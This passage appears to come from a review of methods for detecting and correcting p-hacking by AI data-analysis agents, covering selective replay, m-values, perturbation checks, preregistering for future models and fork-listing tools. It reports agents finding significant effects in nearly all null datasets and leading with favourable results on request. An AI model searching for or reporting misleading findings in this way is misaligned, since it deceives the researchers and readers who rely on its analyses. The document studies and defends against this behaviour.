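The same analysis had an m-value of 0.23, because about 12% of the 811 analyses in a comparison set gave results at least as negative. An agent can therefore choose a result for its significance even if that result is not unusual in the comparison set. Neither number shows whether countries with more immigrants differ in other ways that affect attitudes to welfare.

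Selective replay works only if the agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents an open-ended task on simulated data and reran it 640 times for each of 99 reported analyses. For 19 of them, the agents never chose the same analysis again, so those had no corrected estimate. The method also assumes that an agent's preference for favourable results is about as strong on a small subsample as on the full data. It requires independent units, such as separate people or countries, which rules out most time series and maps.

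The correction also misses some real effects. In a simulated job programme that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 78.8% of datasets, while the corrected test found a significant result in 49.5%. Part of the gap arose because the agent sometimes reported an outcome that the programme had not changed. The reruns can also be expensive. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per run for their agents, so 1,000 reruns at that price would cost $1,680, though simpler tasks would cost less.

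### Data in which nothing should be found

A perturbation check alters the data in a way that has a known consequence and then repeats the analysis. For example, shuffling which people received a treatment should make its effect disappear. Gao and Xiao cite *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski and colleagues (2026), as an example of using such checks on AI analysts.

A check that repeats only the script, and not the agent's choices, can miss how much the conclusion depends on those choices. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna agents reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets without real effects. But when the researchers took scripts that such agents had written and ran them unchanged on new data without effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. Repeating the scripts would have suggested that nothing was wrong, because the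 statistical test was sound and the problem lay in how the agents searched for something to test.

The same pattern appeared with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies and either shuffled the treatment or added an imaginary one. The agents found a significant effect in 97.1% of the 102 resulting datasets, but after selective replay, 5.9% were significant.

Perturbation can also expose a fault in a single specification. For Paper H, Gao and Xiao's agents repeatedly reassigned the treatment at random, so the reassigned treatment could not have had an effect. Paper H's specification still gave an average estimate about four-fifths as large as the published one, because it had not removed a difference that existed before the experiment. When the agents removed that difference, the estimate from the real data fell by about 40% and was far from significant.

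Passing such a check can mean little if the perturbation removes the source of error along with the effect. For example, shuffling immigration figures among countries breaks any link between immigration and attitudes, but also the link between immigration and national wealth. An analysis that mistakes the effect of wealth for an effect of immigration would correctly find nothing in the shuffled data and still be wrong about the real data.

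### Waiting for the next model

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their analysis plan before they collect data. Preregistration offers little protection when the data already exist and anyone can try a hundred prompts in an afternoon. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, publishes it with a list of eligible future models, and runs it on the first one released.

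Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two labelling tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written, although all were presumably written by humans. In the other, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower about 50% of the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

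About 73.9% of the hacked combinations on the review task and 72.7% of those on the diary task failed on the next model. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Only one of the seven combinations that had hacked the latest model at that time still worked on the next eligible release. Someone who preregistered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for a new model.

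The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because 53% is easy to reach by chance with 100 diaries. In the published results, 24% of all valid runs reached it, compared with 27% of runs that followed a hack on the previous model. Choosing a combination that succeeded on one model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next, as the method is designed to ensure. But a conventional one-sided test would require 59%, and only two of the 184 valid runs reached that, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger manipulation. On the review task, hacks carried over somewhat, with 26% of runs that followed a hack also producing one, compared with 12% of all runs.

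The models in these tests only labelled data. An AI analyst makes many more choices, and a user can write some of them into the prompt. For example, almost any future model would follow an instruction to count trading volume in shares. Preregistration for the next model protects against prompts tuned to one model's quirks, but not against a slanted choice of data or method that every model will follow.

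### Analyses that no agent proposes

Both the grid and the m-value depend on which analyses the agents propose. The range can look complete to a reader and still leave out whole approaches. None of the 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's finance experiment, for instance, averaged percentage changes, although most human teams had. Using separate agents to list the options and to judge them doesn't necessarily help, since both groups ran on Claude Opus 5.

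Paper I shows that leaving out one option can make a paper look more robust. The Claude agents found that the treated and comparison groups were already on different trends before the treatment, and they controlled for this in every specification. GPT-5.6-Sol never proposed that control, and its survival rate was 46%, compared with 10% for the Claude agents.

Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models. On the options Gao and Xiao could match between the two assessments, the models gave the same rating 66% of the time. They agreed more on how to estimate an effect (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%). Combining proposals would have filled the gap in Paper I, but it cannot add an option that every model omits.

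A fixed list of forks can also miss choices that analysts made. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point out that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. At least one of the missing choices changed a conclusion. ForkSCOPE instead builds its list from the finished analyses. A language model extracts each decision from the code and links it to the relevant lines. It then groups equivalent decisions under one name and puts mutually exclusive alternatives into the same fork. A person settles uncertain cases.

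This also exposes decisions that appear in the code but not in the written report, such as an unmentioned filter on the data. It cannot reveal a decision that every analyst made the same way, because there is no alternative to compare it with. Adding human analyses to the collection would help, if any were available.

Someone must still decide which options are acceptable. Balaji and colleagues leave this to a person and designed their display to hide how each option would change the result, so that a reviewer has to judge an exclusion or a control variable on its merits. Gao and Xiao's agents rated options before computing estimates for the same reason, but some decisions came later. In Paper A, the reviewing agent found that a placebo test overlapped with the real policy date, and the researchers report results from a corrected version. The correction was reasonable, but it changed the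 joint test of all the estimates from non-significant (p = 0.09) to significant (p = 0.035).

### What the prompts would add

A reader who sees only the regression from the think-tank example would not know that the user had asked for the most compelling finding. With the prompt, readers could learn this and repeat the run. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated it on the full data, 13 of 20 runs led with the same analysis. With an anti-immigration version of the prompt, 11 of 20 did. The prompt's political slant seems to have made little difference, which nobody could have learned from the original report.

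An m-value also means little without the prompts used to produce its comparison set, since different personas can change the value. Miao and colleagues want researchers to fix and report the agent, personas and prompts, though they note that model updates will still prevent exact repetition. Thomas and colleagues provide a preregistration template that covers the full prompt, the model settings, the treatment of invalid answers and the rule for choosing the model.

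If a report includes only the final prompt, readers cannot tell whether the user saw earlier results, reworded the request and started again. Selective replay cannot correct for this. A dated record of every prompt would show such revisions within a project, but not runs the user made elsewhere and left out. Preregistering the prompt for a future model is a stronger safeguard, because the user cannot try it on that model beforehand.

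Gao and Xiao suggest that authors also list the important alternatives they considered and explain why they rejected them. In the ten papers they examined, the authors had not discussed most of the choices that could overturn a result. When authors had explicitly defended a choice, the agents' assessment often supported it.
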